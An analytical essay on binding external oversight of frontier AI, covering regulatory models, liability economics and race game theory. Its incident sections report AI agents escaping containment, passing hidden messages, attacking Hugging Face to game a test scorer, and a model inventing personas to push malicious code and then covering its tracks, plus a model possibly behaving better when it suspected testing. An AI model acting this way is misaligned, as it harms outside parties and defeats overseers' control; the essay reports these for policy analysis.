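# Binding external oversight and ethical limits for frontier AI development: the arguments for and against

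## What counts as external oversight, and how strict it can be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models can write, program, analyse documents and operate other software. Much of what outsiders know about their dangers comes from the developers, the companies and laboratories that train them. Developers test their own models under safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Many people argue that this is not enough. They want developers to answer to outside bodies with legal power over them, and some kinds of development banned on ethical grounds. Others think such constraints would be futile, harmful or open to abuse.

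Sources differ on how many developers there are. Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples of "frontier labs". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the American total at five to ten firms, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist and former US energy official Steven Koonin (2026) writes of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions. A regulator could know ten firms by name and visit them all, but could not do the same with hundreds of institutions spread across the world. Much of the disagreement about oversight starts from this difference.

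The feared harms fall into three groups. People might misuse the models, above all for large cyberattacks or for making biological weapons. Developers might lose control of systems that act on their own and deceive the people who run them, possibly while still in training. The worst feared outcome of either is existential harm, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The third group is societal harm, which is damage across a society that falls short of existential harm, such as lost jobs, surveillance, disrupted infrastructure, or power concentrated in a few companies. A model need not be especially dangerous to cause it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hypothetical AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. A single successful attack on it could make other systems fail across the economy, much as trouble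 at a large bank spreads.

### Three tests

Oversight is external if the developer does not own, appoint or control the body that checks it. It is binding if a developer that refuses to cooperate faces a legal penalty, or if someone has the power to stop the activity. Forms of oversight also differ in whether the outside body can step in before harm occurs or only afterwards.

A single bill can combine safety requirements with liability for harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers submit plans for preventing "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer neglected its duties and such a harm followed. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance, but the state can seek damages only after the harm has occurred.

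The tests are harder to apply than to state, for example when the developer pays the auditor. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed an accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, though *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

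Under the accord, the developer pays its auditor, and the findings go to a committee of the developer's own board. Such an audit may still find something important, but it fails the independence test because the developer chooses the auditor, and it fails the force test because the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary. The fee is not really the problem, since listed companies also pay their financial auditors. But the law requires those audits, and a regulator inspects the auditing firms.

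The members of a company's own safety board may have no other tie to the company and may have real authority to hold back a model, but the company appoints them and can usually change their powers. Ball and Ramakrishnan include a company quietly abolishing an internal safeguard among the risks that regulation should cover. That is a reason to have outsiders check a safety board rather than let the board replace them.

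The hardest case is a government review that is called voluntary but that no developer dares refuse, and the United States has been testing something close to it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance, so on paper a developer can refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but stressed how much machinery it creates, including a government-managed review window before release.

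Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law, on export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, without a licence. The department sent the instruction in a secret letter without warning, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Anthropic then withdrew both models for all users. Rep. Liccardo called the step an apparently significant new application of export control powers to AI in a letter from his office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Two weeks later the department allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved recipients. By then, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining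 controls ended on 30 June, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) described as an 18-day standoff.

None of these accounts reports that Anthropic had refused a review, so this is not a clear case of the government punishing a refusal, but it showed every other developer what the government could do. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the review was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, under a framework that the administration had not published. That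 same month, the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

If the force test depends on the consequences of refusing, this review is probably binding in practice. But it lacks the other features that binding rules normally have. Developers have no public criteria to check themselves against, and the order gives them no right they could enforce in court.

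### The scale of strictness

Proposals for oversight differ mainly in how much they let the outsider do. In rising order:

| Step | What it lets an outsider do |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Read what the developer reports about its models, tests and incidents |
| Third-party audit | Compare the developer's safety claims with non-public evidence |
| Supervision | Demand information at any time and use discretion to order changes, as bank supervisors do |
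| Pre-release approval | Keep a particular model off the market until it passes a review |
| Licence | Refuse or withdraw a developer's permission to build or release frontier models |
| Pacing | Limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models advance, even if each model passes its tests |
| Ban | Forbid an activity outright |

Ball and Ramakrishnan outline most of this range without choosing a point on it. Their minimum is a duty to disclose risky activities and newly discovered capabilities. Their intermediate options are risk management plans, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. Their strictest option is regulation like that of nuclear power plants, with an operating licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

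Koonin supports supervision but rejects approval before release, because he doubts that any fixed test could keep up with such flexible and fast-changing products. He would have developers keep detailed records of capabilities, safety evaluations, incidents and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and let a government body inspect them in confidence. The difference between supervision and approval is smaller than it looks, though, because Koonin also likes the bank examiner's power to require a fix before a problem becomes a public crisis, and an official who can insist on a fix can often delay a release.

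Other neighbouring steps are also hard to tell apart. Writers often use "licensing" both for approval, which covers one model at one moment, and for a licence, which is a standing permission that the authority can later take away. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They count as supervision unless they have a veto. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside companies, let the Commerce Secretary block releases, and allow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to tackle pacing directly.

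A higher step does not always burden a developer more. A ban on one narrow activity may have no effect on it, while a licence requirement for all frontier work could determine whether it stays in business. This is why Koonin can oppose pre-release approval and still favour international prohibitions on, for instance, AI-assisted design of biological weapons. Whether oversight is binding also varies independently of the step. An audit, for example, can be voluntary or required by law.

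### Development or use, models or companies

A rule must also specify what it regulates. Koonin complains that "regulate AI" conflates two different projects: regulating use, which covers what an employer, bank, hospital or police force does with an AI system, and regulating development, which covers the research and large-scale training that produce the next generation of models. Koonin accepts that regulating use is workable and already under way, but argues that its success makes regulating development seem more credible than it is, since no country alone can limit what the rest of the world builds.

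Ball and Ramakrishnan are much less comfortable with rules on how AI is used. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments wherever AI made a decision with a material effect on access to jobs, credit or health care. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a small firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They add that rules on use are poorly suited to catching some of the worst dangers. For example, if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users have little chance of noticing.

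An approval rule that applied only at release would not cover models that developers use only internally. A developer might use a powerful model to trade on financial markets or to help build its successor without ever offering it to the public.

Rules on development can regulate either models or the companies that make them. Model-based rules usually apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The compute figure was a rough stand-in for the next generation of models, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that point.

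The bill's training threshold soon became outdated. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering a question. A training threshold does not count that computation. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have escaped the bill. How to count training computation is also open to dispute, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to include a failed training run or the computation used to produce artificial training data. If the law instead specified the dangerous property itself, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for it.

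Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than individual models. In their illustrative wording, the law would apply to a developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on advanced AI research. It could then cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as theft of secret algorithms, sabotage by an employee, or two models that are dangerous only in combination. A company might try to split itself up to stay under the limit, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be hard to hide with so few firms at the frontier. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers too small to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. They also allow for a combined approach, in which training one very large model brings the whole company under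 the rules.

### Principles, limits and duties

An ethical principle, such as fairness or the avoidance of harm, is a consideration to weigh against others, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. An ethical limit rules out an option whatever its benefits. A red line is an ethical limit that forbids a capability or a use. A legal duty is a requirement that some authority can enforce, whether or not it has any moral content.

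A legal duty and an ethical limit do not always occur together. The White House accord relies on moral commitment and creates no legal duty, although its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. SB 1047 would have imposed a legal duty of reasonable care, but that is not an ethical limit, because what counts as reasonable depends on the risks and costs of each case. Koonin's proposed prohibitions resemble red lines, but he defends them by weighing severe harms against few benefits, so a large new benefit could reopen the question. Someone who supported the same statute but held the prohibition as an ethical limit would refuse to reopen it.

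### The United States, the European Union and China in December 2026

In the United States, practice is stricter than the law. State law, already in force in California and due to follow in New York in January 2027, mostly requires disclosure. The federal accord adds audits without legal force, while the administration's handling of new models amounts to approval before release. Hashim and colleagues remark that a pending licensing bill would in effect formalise that approval. The European Union relies on supervision. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, impose fines and, as a last resort, order a model off the market. The Act also bans certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, but a general-purpose model needs no approval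 before release. China's published rules come closest to requiring such approval. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Those checks focus on the content the service produces, and they apply when it reaches the public, not when a developer trains the underlying model.

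## Harm that falls on outsiders and cannot be undone

The most common argument for binding oversight is about who bears the loss when a frontier model does damage. It has four steps:

1. Frontier AI could cause very large harm.
2. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company that built the model.
3. Courts and compensation could not repair it afterwards.
4. So someone other than the company must have the power to act beforehand.

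Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the standard example is pollution. A factory owner who does not pay for dirty water downstream will clean too little of it, even if he means no harm. The law usually lets the people downstream sue. A factory that has to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it, and no official needs to know anything about water treatment. If courts could make AI developers pay for whatever harm they cause, there would be much less need to inspect them, so the case for inspection depends heavily on whether compensation would fail.

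### When lawsuits are not enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

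Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. Developers know more about their models than any regulator, which is a good reason to hesitate before putting officials in charge. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, since courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. The difference in cost matters less for frontier AI because there are few companies to inspect; Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten in the United States.

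Regulation has the advantage over lawsuits when a company could not pay in full for the harm it caused or might never be sued. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

The ability to pay matters so much because a developer cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $2 billion on a precaution. Society could lose the full $1 trillion, but the developer could lose only $50 billion.

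| | Society | The developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Expected saving | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving minus the $2 billion cost | $3 billion gain | $1.75 billion loss |

The developer declines the precaution, although its benefit to everyone else exceeds its cost. Managers can make this choice without being reckless if they consider only the company's own money.

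The result depends on how much the company is worth. A developer worth $400 billion would break even on the precaution, and Google's parent company is worth far more than that. But even a developer that could afford the whole trillion dollars would decline the precaution if it put the chance of having to pay below 40%, because its expected saving would then fall below $2 billion. It might expect not to pay because nobody could trace the harm to its model, because a court would blame the person who misused it, or because the harm was existential and no court would be left.

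The table leaves out a personal reason for the developer's managers to take care, since extinction would kill them too. This reason is weak, though, if each manager counts only their own life and not eight billion, or believes that a competitor will take the same risk anyway. Benefits also spill over to outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If the precaution delayed a useful model, and the delay cost the public more than $3 billion, society would be better off without the precaution. The example therefore supports precautions that are cheap compared with the harm they prevent, but not all precautions.

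### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Some people who accept all of this would still rather reform liability law than create a regulator. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the developer pays even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argued for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts already treat blasting with explosives. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

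If the $50 billion developer in the example must hold insurance for the full $1 trillion, a fair premium is $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. Spending $2 billion on the precaution then saves $5 billion in premiums, so the developer takes it, and no official has to work out what the precaution should be. The insurance requirement also stops a developer that can't afford the premium from building the model.

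Insurance gives a developer a reason to take precautions only if the insurer can tell whether it has taken them. If the premium is the same either way, an insured developer has even less reason for care than an uninsured one, because someone else now pays for the accident. An insurer would need to see test results, inspect security and probably talk to staff, which is much of what supporters of oversight want an auditor to do. It would also have little to base a price on, since no AI disaster of this size has happened. And an insurer with $100 billion could not pay for a trillion dollars of damage either. Because it too would go bankrupt in the worst case, it has the same reason as the developer to give that case too little thought.

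Weil would get around this by making developers pay for near misses. When a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, the court would add punitive damages for the larger, uninsurable risk. The developer would then pay for that risk before a disaster happened. The idea is ingenious, but it works only if small accidents come before large ones, and a jury would have to put a figure on a catastrophe that did not occur.

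The economics also gives little reason to choose only one of liability and regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that using both is often best, because regulators make mistakes when they lack information and companies with too few assets take too little care. The United States uses both for nuclear power. A reactor's owner needs a licence, and must also carry insurance and pay into a shared pool after a serious accident.

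### The attack on Hugging Face

All of these calculations assume that frontier AI can cause very large harm. Two incidents in July 2026 provided limited evidence about harm to outsiders.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Copies of the models, called agents, each worked alone on a task, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in the company's systems, reached the internet and began leaving messages for each other. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

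OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to try to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to get round.

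The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, though OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and that staff worked around the clock.

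OpenAI could have caught the attack earlier. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It did not use a precaution it already had, and some of the harm fell on another company.

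That fits the externality argument imperfectly, because OpenAI was also harmed. The agents took over one of its research clusters, and OpenAI delayed training runs and put its largest planned one on hold. It had plenty of selfish reasons to switch the monitoring on, so it is at least as likely to have left it off by mistake as because it calculated that others would bear the harm. An outside inspector might have caught the mistake, or might have missed it too.

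The damage was repairable, since Hugging Face can add up its costs and OpenAI can presumably pay them. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) says that liability for such agents could well fall on the company that created them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but a court could award damages for carelessness without finding any.

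But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on 21 July. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might never have found anyone to sue. Shavell described this chance of escaping a lawsuit, and here it depended largely on the honesty of the company that would have been sued.

The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. The three researchers spent a total of six days at its offices, took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident.

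### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In the second incident, the tester was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models before and after release. Between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was testing agents' hacking skills on a simulated network, some of the agents turned to real people on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

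In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs affected real people and organisations, though AISI found no lasting harm.

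AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Both choices were common practice, and the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered them quickly enough as models improved. It stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came from general network security because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. An outside tester can put strangers at risk much as a developer can, so more external testing would require strict containment for the testers too.

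A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the case in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although it usually answered, when asked with the same notes, that an attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 attempts. Five of the six other Anthropic and OpenAI models tested also frequently attacked after seeing the same kind of evidence. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which the researchers suspect behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's next model took such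 actions more often than its predecessors.

An inspector who relied on interviewing the model would have passed it, because its answers about right and wrong poorly predicted what it did during a long, difficult task.

Other cases came to light that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models entered outside systems after a configuration error had connected a test to the internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. Meta reported a similar error. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the incidents as alike, since the OpenAI agents broke out while AISI had left a way out. But the incidents shared a lack of monitoring, and Martin told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring."

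All of this happened in security tests with safeguards reduced or off, and no one has reported an injury or a large financial loss. It is good evidence that current models will sometimes attack outsiders without being told to, but much weaker evidence for a trillion-dollar harm, which would require a more skilled model, access to something more important, or defenders who failed. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and judged, fairly pessimistically, that it "might be the last one we get".

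### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against expecting catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose wide-ranging effects took decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. It also distinguishes capability from power, arguing that a very capable model can do little until people connect it to something that matters, and that people can limit those connections.

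On this view, most defences belong at the point of attack. Criminals will always find some model that writes a convincing fraudulent email, so improving email filters is better than making every model refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general approach resilience. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies because they think this would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those companies failed.

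In a September 2025 guide, they clarified that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later they wrote a joint essay with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The two sides agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency, auditing and incident reporting would help. They still disagreed about how soon to expect AI far beyond today's, but both supported letting outsiders examine what developers are doing.

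The July incidents count partly against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption protects against harm, because a model can do harm before anyone adopts it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no customers, and nobody had connected it to the outside systems it entered. It reached them by breaking through the controls OpenAI had set up to isolate it. UK AISI drew the same lesson, that harm can come from agents in internal research as well as from misuse of public products.

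However, ordinary defences worked in the institute's case. A careful maintainer and a cautious member of the public stopped the attack, and any security engineer would recognise the precautions that were missing. AISI warned that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. How reassuring this is depends on whether defenders will improve as fast as the models do.

Resilience also takes work, and most of that work falls on people other than the developer. A volunteer who maintains free software has to examine each contribution more carefully, and a company like Hugging Face has to staff its security desk at weekends. These may well be the most effective precautions available, but they are still a burden that developers impose on outsiders, which was the original complaint.

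### Present harms that escape the courts

Other critics think that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued this in 2023 in reply to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, data taken without permission, the spread of fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

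Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with about 10,800 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is decent evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle whether a parliament with time for only one AI bill will choose the right one.

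The case for oversight depends on harm that falls on outsiders and that courts will not remedy, not on a risk of extinction. Many societal harms fit that description better than a cyberattack does.

In most legal systems, a translator who loses clients to AI has no claim, because taking customers by offering something cheaper is lawful competition. Even where someone has acted wrongly, the victims may not be able to show which company's model caused the harm, since several companies sell similar models and thousands of businesses build products on them. The losses may also be too small to pursue. If 50 million people each lose $100, the total is $5 billion, but no single victim has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. Class actions help only when the victims' claims have enough in common. Suing over concentrated power is harder still, because American federal courts require a concrete injury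 that the claimant can trace to the defendant, and merely living in a less equal country does not qualify.

These gaps justify some public action, but not necessarily oversight of developers. An inspector who tests a model before release learns very little about how it will affect wages over five years. Taxes, unemployment insurance, competition law and rules on how employers may use AI address the problem more directly, and a government can adopt them without inspecting AI developers.

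Dependence on a single AI service, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, is an exception. A long failure would cause many small losses at once, and the service's terms of use would probably exclude most claims. Only the developer would know beforehand how fragile the service was. An outside body with the power to demand this information could then insist on backups, as regulators already do with banks' payment systems.

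## Competition between developers as a reason for common rules

A developer that cared about outsiders as much as about its own profits might still take too few precautions because of its competitors. Testing a model for three more months means paying for wages and computing time, but the greater risk is that a rival releases something better in the meantime and takes the customers, the investors and the best researchers. If every developer reasons this way, all of them may move faster than any of them would like. Supporters of common rules conclude that only a rule binding every developer would let any one of them slow down.

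Under the externality argument, companies would resist a precaution because other people bear the loss, but under the race argument they may want the rule themselves, which would explain why some have asked for one. The race argument holds only if a developer that slows down alone loses a good deal by it and the rule covers enough of its rivals.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. The numbers measure how good the result is for the developer making the choice, counting its profits and any disaster it would suffer.

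| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Developer rushes | 4 | 2 |

A developer gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful if its rival is careful, and 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful if its rival rushes. Rushing is better either way, so both developers rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Promises don't help, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise to be careful still does better by breaking its own.

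Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for rushing. Rushing then yields 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a rushing one, while care still yields 3 and 1. Both developers therefore choose care, neither is penalized, and each ends up one point better off than before the rule. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator always caught the offender. If it caught only half of all rushing, a penalty of 2 would average 1, and rushing and care would yield the same expected payoff.

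A third developer might be beyond the regulator's reach, perhaps because it is abroad or too small for the law to cover. If each developer plays the same game against both of the others and adds up its results, then without a rule all three rush and get 4 each. If a penalty keeps the two regulated developers careful, each still gets 4 (3 against the other and 1 against the outsider), while the outsider gets 8. The penalty also has to be larger, above 2, because rushing now gains a point against each of two rivals.

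With more developers, each regulated company gains a point for every regulated rival and loses a point for every outsider. A rule that covers four of five developers therefore makes those four better off, but if it covers only two, they end up worse off and would have good reason to oppose it. So it matters a great deal whether the frontier consists of ten firms or of Koonin's hundreds of institutions. The public might still gain from a rule that the regulated companies dislike, if two careful developers and one reckless one are safer than three reckless ones. The outsider may also depend on the companies it is racing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less worth stealing.

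The result also depends on how much a lone rusher gains. If a developer's fear of causing a disaster itself lowers that payoff from 4 to 2.5, it would do best to take care if its rival does, and to rush if its rival rushes. Developers in this position need assurance that their rivals will take care more than they need a penalty for rushing. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic described its own preferences in roughly these terms in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A developer with the payoffs in the table would keep going while its rivals paused. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies could make cooperation easier by building trust and by reducing how much the winner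 gains over the loser.

### Racing to the Precipice

AI developers differ in ability and can choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

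A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

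Every team in the model bears the full harm of a disaster, so the externality problem is largely absent. Teams still cut safety because a small cut raises their chance of winning.

The researchers solved the model for three states of knowledge. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, which makes the largest possible difference in skill worth twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

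| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams increases the danger. More surprisingly, so does giving them information about capabilities. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether reducing safety would make the difference, and when there are only two teams, the risk isn't worth taking. When all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead keeps a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is a full point ahead takes every precaution.

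Both findings have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats a large field. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. In every case, it is safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own.

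That weakens the case for public disclosure, because developers can learn from published capability tests how close their rivals are. It weakens the case for confidential inspection less. However, developers already advertise their test scores when they release a model, so the race is fairly public even without regulation, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. They also suggested encouraging teams to merge. Having fewer teams would reduce the danger in most versions of the model, but mergers would concentrate power in fewer companies, which is one of the societal harms that oversight is supposed to prevent.

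*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, models a race of many rounds in which developers copy strategies that have worked for others. Skipping safety procedures is faster and cheaper, but it risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. When the prize was close, developers that ignored safety tended to win, but a rule against risk-taking helped only when the likelihood of a setback was in a middle range. If setbacks were very likely, developers chose safety without a rule, and if they were very unlikely, society gained more from speed. When the prize was far off, society would do better under some conditions by encouraging risks.

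In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), the same researchers modelled a race in which developers chose whether to sign a safety pledge and were punished only if they signed and then broke it. This worked better than punishing all risk-taking and produced good outcomes in every short race they examined. The result is more favourable to voluntary agreements than that of the two-developer game, but it still depends on somebody enforcing the pledge.

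In these models, competition makes AI less safe under some conditions but not others, and the case for a common rule is strongest when the prize is close, the rivals are evenly matched and each badly wants the others not to win. The models are not enough to determine what a government should do in 2026, because nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic or knows whether the danger lies in the middle range.

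### Testimony from inside the companies

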